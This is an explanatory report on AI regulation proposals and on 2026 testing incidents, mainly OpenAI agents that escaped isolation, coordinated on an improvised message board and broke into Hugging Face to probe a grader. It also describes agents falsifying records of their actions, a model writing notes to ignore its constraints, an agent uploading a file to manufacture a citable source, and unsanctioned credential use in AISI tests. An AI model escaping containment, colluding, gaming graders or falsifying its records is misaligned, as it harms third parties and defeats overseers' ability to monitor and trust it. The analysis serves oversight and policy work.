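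Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the call in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must slow capability growth to give risk prevention time to catch up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies, and the government could block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a model much stronger than its predecessors to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

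Embedded evaluators would address the problem that Apollo identified, because they could see a model while it was still in training or internal use. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", running without the company's permission. Apollo has since announced a pilot in which six of its staff work inside OpenAI for four months, assessing models during training, evaluation and internal use.

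Both exercises depended on the companies' consent. A legal right of access would matter most when a company had found something it would rather not show. Evaluators would also need someone outside the company to report to, because an evaluator who may tell only the company about a danger adds little outside authority.

The proposed wait is far longer than Anthropic's 24-hour review. If it had started for Mythos Preview when internal use began on 24 February, staff could not have used the model to help build its successor until some time between 25 April and 25 May. That would have given evaluators time to find its skill at writing exploits, which testers found within weeks. But evaluators might still have missed the much rarer cover-ups, so a useful waiting period would need to include a lot of realistic use under close supervision.

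The power to block training is harder to design. An emergent capability may not exist when the run begins, so officials would have to judge the plan from forecasts, earlier models and the company's safeguards. They could instead approve a run in stages and review checkpoints. This would give them more evidence, but a capability that appeared between reviews could still surprise them.

### Regulatory capture and liability

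Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning an industry shaping regulation to serve itself. Anthropic can afford lawyers, embedded evaluators and a three-month delay, but a new company with six months of funding might not survive the same rules, leaving established companies with less competition.

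In an interview reported in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), Sacks argued that developers are responsible for safety and that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he prefers product liability, where companies pay for the harm their products cause, to requiring a regulator's approval. On this view, a company that fears its own model can slow down without asking for a law that also binds everyone else.

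Some supporters of regulation also distrust Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also thinks regulation is necessary but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Their objection supports having an independent regulator write the rules instead of the companies.

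Lawmakers can also limit the burden on small companies, as California and New York already do with a $500 million revenue threshold. The waiting period would bind whichever company first built a much stronger model, so it might well restrain Anthropic before its rivals. But if every company had to wait in turn, the leader could keep its lead, and the charge of self-interest would remain.

An advantage of liability is that officials don't need to predict which abilities will appear. It works less well during research deployment. Product liability mostly concerns products that a company supplies to others, and a model that only its developer uses may not be one. Europe's new strict rules, which take effect on 9 December 2026, apply to products on the market. A lawsuit also comes after the harm, and a large enough disaster could cost more than the company is worth. The Institute for Security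 and Technology regards liability for severe harm as a backstop to evaluation, and combining the two seems more promising.

### Lost competitiveness

The competitive objection is that rules bind only the companies under their jurisdiction. If American developers wait while foreign ones continue, the most capable models may end up with companies that take fewer precautions. Differences between state laws add to the burden on companies. Levi and colleagues describe the American laws as an emerging patchwork, and a company may have to report the same incident to three states under different deadlines.

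Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that AI capabilities, measured by the length of the tasks that models can complete, double about every four months. If a company stopped all progress while a rival continued on this trend, a rough calculation suggests that the length of tasks the rival's models can complete would grow by about 40% in 60 days and 67% in 90 days. The actual loss to the waiting company should be smaller, because it could continue its research with older models. The loss would be serious if the two companies started level, but modest if the waiting company were a year ahead.

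Competition also makes it hard for a company to slow down alone. A rule that binds all American developers would at least remove their fear of falling behind one another. In their letter, the employees ask for an international effort because a domestic rule can't bind foreign developers. Duplicated paperwork is easier to fix. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that Illinois must identify federal rules at least as strict as its own, so that a company can satisfy both at once. The other two states can also accept federal incident reporting in place of their own.

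### Limited expertise in government

An agency that can't understand the models can do little with even well-designed powers. Most of the best specialists work for the companies, which can pay them more and give them far more computing power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

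The number of evaluations could also overwhelm an agency. Suppose five companies each produce a major model every two months, and each evaluation occupies one team for six weeks. An agency with two teams would finish about 17 of the 30 evaluations needed each year. If the law let companies proceed when the agency missed its deadline, the other 13 models would go ahead without a completed evaluation. If the law made companies wait, the queue would grow and the agency would come under pressure to approve models quickly.

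But four teams would be enough in this example, and that is a small organisation by government standards. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five leading developers, so a government-run assessment might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new market of private assessors. New York will charge large developers for the cost of running its office, so the office need not rely on general taxes. Officials can also bring in outside specialists, as METR's work with four companies suggests. Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that AI has developed faster than the institutions that should check it, which is a reason to start building those institutions before an emergency.

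### Secrecy

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep information about unreleased models private. A report that a model can attack a certain kind of system can help thieves choose which model to steal and help attackers find weaknesses in such systems. Each agency that receives the report adds to the risk of a leak. Some people may also worry that a government would want to use a dangerous new ability itself.

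To prevent leaks, California's and New York's laws exempt reports on internal use from public records requests and limit which officials can read them. Companies can also remove sensitive details from the documents they publish, though they must explain why and keep the full version for five years. A report about a new ability could leave out the method and give only the kind of system at risk, the strength of the evidence and the restrictions in place.

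Confidentiality protects the company and the public from attackers, but it also makes the regulator's work hard to check. Starting in 2027, California will publish only anonymous, combined information about incidents. If a regulator accepted a weak explanation from one company, readers of that information would probably never find out.

Voluntary access does not solve this problem either. METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published in November 2026, was the most extensive independent study of its kind. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the published version left out most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power the company devoted to safety was dropped partway through. An evaluator with a legal right to that information could have completed the check, even if the public never saw the figures.

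## What the 2026 testing incidents show about monitoring and reporting

In July 2026, AI models in security tests broke into third parties' computer systems. OpenAI and outside investigators have documented one of these attacks, on the company Hugging Face, almost day by day. Their accounts make it possible to ask whether a threshold, a continuing assessment or a legal duty would have stopped it sooner.

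### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, it had turned off the safeguards its products use to block dangerous requests. The models ran as agents in isolated environments that were supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents found previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on 41 of its machines and copied some private data and code.

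Much of the activity came from an internal research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and that the company never planned to release. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

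The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, although early accounts described them as looking for the answers. METR found that they had worked out how to produce a correct answer to any task within hours, but believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The table counts days from 11 July, when agents first entered Hugging Face's production systems.

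| Date | Event | Days from entry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent in a training run tries to get around its internet block and fails | 64 before |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an internal team notices at about this time | 46 before |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in the research network | 14 before |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents had taken over an internal service | 6 before |
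| 8 July | Agents regain internet access, a day after testing resumes | 3 before |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement | 5 after |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests | 8 after |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | 9 after |
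| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible | 10 after |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model | 14 after |

### Who noticed first

When OpenAI (2026) announced its models' role on 21 July, it wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally and acknowledged that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems. According to the technical report, OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's network, and its staff saw no link to Hugging Face until the next day.

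Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week", so the company found the intrusion within five days of entry. The company did not yet know whose model was behind the attack. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible. OpenAI's technical report does not mention OpenAI reporting the incident to any authority.

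Hugging Face was the first to detect the intrusion, but more than six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen the behaviour that led to it. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 55 days after the first unauthorised internet access on 26 May. It then told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day.

A failure to escalate accounts for most of those 55 days. Responders investigating the alert on 27 June traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using an internal service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board. They had the service rebuilt, which happened to erase the board, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

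Containment was also slow. On 19 July, agents based on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of the same service. OpenAI had reported all versions of the research model shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another checkpoint from the same family and shut that down too.

### Capability, propensity and containment at OpenAI

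The attack involved a serious containment failure, since the agents should never have been able to reach the internet or one another. But stronger containment would not have made the models less capable or less inclined to attempt an attack.

OpenAI ran the test because it expected the models to be good at exploiting software, so that skill was not a complete surprise. Large-scale cooperation between agents that were supposed to be working alone is a better candidate for an emergent capability. METR found that the agents reached milestones together they could not have reached separately. OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. The training therefore supplied part of the ability, but nobody at OpenAI seems to have expected the models to use it in this way.

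The evidence about propensity is clearer. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Instructions do not remove a skill, so most of the drop must come from a change in what the model tends to do.

Impossible tasks made the tendency worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Some agents under the same pressure refused to join the attack because they judged it unethical.

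OpenAI's training had also rewarded related behaviour. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the original and received a high score. When OpenAI reviewed one of the research model's training runs, it found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply. During the delay after 26 May, the dangerous model kept running, and training continued while the agents had a message board and a route to the internet. That training probably strengthened the habits that led to the attack.

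### Break-ins during tests of Anthropic's models

Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). The company already knew that its models could write working exploits, so the break-ins are weak evidence of a new capability. To tell whether they reflect a dangerous tendency or faulty containment, one would need to know whether the models recognised that their targets were real. If the models thought the targets were part of the exercise, they may only have been following instructions.

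A test of OpenAI's models by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, shows how a model can make that mistake. Irregular told the models they had no internet access, but it had set up the environment incorrectly and they did have access (OpenAI, 2026). The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into that website through a basic security flaw. This was mainly a containment failure, since the model was expected to have the skill and to try to attack the named target.

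### The UK institute's evaluation

AISI deliberately gave models internet access in a test that began on 25 July. The models had to break into a simulated network and could go online for tools. AISI had listed several systems as off limits but had not told the models what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

Three days later, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. The institute contained the activity within about an hour and identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which opened accounts with outside services and used a credential that another company's agent had left exposed. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after discovering the activity, and OpenAI published its account of the incident the next day.

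GPT-5.6 Sol also made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, though the setup did not work. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the model's actions unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the simulated network and were not needed to complete the task. The other 17 events involved another company's models.

AISI said the missing guidance on internet use may have contributed to GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, which makes the evidence about propensity hard to interpret. The model went further than the task required, but it had no clear rule about the internet to break. If a model did the same after receiving clear limits, missing guidance could not explain it. AISI had also deliberately loosened containment by opening the internet connection itself. The actions do not point to a new capability either, because opening accounts and reusing an exposed credential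 are ordinary skills.

### The outside investigation

After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, The Decoder reports. OpenAI agreed to a narrower inquiry. Two METR staff and one researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents because of the volume of material, and they describe these agents as often unreliable.

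The inquiry still produced evidence that was missing from OpenAI's first announcement. For example, in more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. These were small experiments, aimed mostly at the automatic grader and rarely at people. But a company that relies on transcripts to monitor its agents needs to know that the agents have learned to falsify their records.

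OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out what its staff saw in May. The inquiry also did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of the company's own investigation. The most important question for oversight is why staff let the tests continue after seeing warning signs, and the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of that.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, though METR says the report notes any removals that were important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

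### New rules for monitoring and disclosure

Before the attack, OpenAI had software that checked many of its models' written reasoning for misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. A severe alert summons staff at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also specifying who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

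OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face, and at least nine days before the actual alert on 19 July. This is encouraging, but OpenAI used its knowledge of the incident to improve its search for this kind of behaviour, so the monitors may do less well on an unfamiliar incident. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if the staff on call had responded as they did on 27 June.

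Another disclosure followed in September, this time under pressure. Researchers reported that OpenAI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki in May. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour.

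OpenAI announced the framework on 16 September, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour during training or evaluation. In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its normal constraints. In another, an agent uploaded a file to the public internet without asking the user, to create an online source it could cite for an answer it had calculated. Neither example required a striking new skill, so a company that reported only new capabilities would have left them out.

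The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI decides what to investigate and publish, and can change the rules. Regular reports would still help outsiders see whether a behaviour is becoming more common, provided the company also says how many training runs and tests it examined.

### The limits of three cases

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all came from cybersecurity tests, in which evaluators told models to attack something and often removed safeguards. They provide little evidence about how models behave in ordinary office work, or about unexpected abilities in other fields such as biology. They also can't show how often tests go wrong, because nobody has published the number of comparable tests that ended safely, and the count leaves out any incidents that went unnoticed or unreported.

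Comparing companies would be unfair for a similar reason. A company that investigated less would have less to report, and OpenAI looks worst partly because it published a 38-page account and let outsiders read its transcripts.

The cases also cannot prove that a different rule would have prevented the harm. The dates show when someone could have acted, but not whether they would have recognised the danger or chosen the right response.

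### Whether a threshold would have helped

An ordinary capability threshold would probably have done little to protect Hugging Face. Companies test a model to decide whether it has reached a threshold, and in this case the test caused the harm. A company could avoid this by assuming that an untested model has reached the next threshold until the results show otherwise. Under that assumption, OpenAI would have needed much stronger isolation before starting ExploitGym. It came closer to this approach with Astra in August.

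A threshold based on behaviour looks more useful. Suppose OpenAI had promised to stop any run in which an agent reached the internet without permission, and to restart it only once a named person approved. The rule would have applied on 26 May, 46 days before the agents entered Hugging Face. It might also have stopped training from reinforcing the behaviour.

Training produces many minor violations, and a rule that stopped a run for each one would halt almost all research. OpenAI says that most cheating is simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. The severity levels it is now developing are a reasonable compromise, but they will work only if staff cannot easily reclassify a serious violation as minor when a deadline is close.

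### Whether continuing assessment would have helped

Continuing assessment suits this kind of evidence because nobody has to define every warning sign in advance. The message board, the network alert and the takeover of an internal service each had a fairly innocent explanation, but a reviewer who knew about all three on 5 July would have had good reason to keep the tests closed, or at least to run them without the shared service.

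Even the alert on 27 June probably justified a pause. If an attack on another company would have done 100 times as much harm as stopping the test for a few days, a 1% chance of such an attack was enough to justify stopping. The on-call staff may not have considered that possibility, since no AI system had done anything like it before.

But OpenAI did reassess the situation on 5 and 6 July. It repaired the flaws it had found, notified the software's developer and restarted the tests. The assessment failed because the people making it lacked information that colleagues already had. Periodic risk reports would have been too slow to help, because the sequence from first internet access to attribution took less than two months. OpenAI needed one person or team that received every such signal and had the power to keep a test closed.

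Restrictions also need exceptions for people responding to an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the intrusion with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. Its staff switched to an openly available model they could run themselves. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders. A company that restricts a powerful model should be able to arrange such access within hours.

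### Whether a legal duty would have helped

California's reporting law was already in force, but the state's emergency services office said at a hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the attack injured nobody, so it could be reportable only under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers, which also requires signs of a materially higher catastrophic risk.

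Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The findings about falsified transcripts, published on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, strengthen the case that the agents were deceptive. It is still debatable whether deceiving an automatic grader counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the attack showed a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need a full investigation to answer such questions, even though a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They propose that companies report unexpected events that reveal advanced capabilities or safety failures, starting with a short notice and giving the details later.

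Whether a broader reporting duty would have protected Hugging Face depends on when the deadline started. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of the internal team's observation in late May, officials would have known roughly six weeks before the attack. If the period had started with the alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 22 July, a day after OpenAI went public. Officials would also have had to understand an early report well enough to ask for a pause, and staff who did not think the behaviour worth escalating might not have thought it worth reporting.

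A legal duty to report would have made more difference to what the public learned afterwards. In the wiki incident, OpenAI knew what had happened and said nothing until journalists found out. If the employees' account is right, a 72-hour reporting deadline would have alerted the state weeks earlier. California's attorney general has opened an investigation that is not bound by the limits OpenAI set for METR, and OpenAI has since called for the state to strengthen its law.
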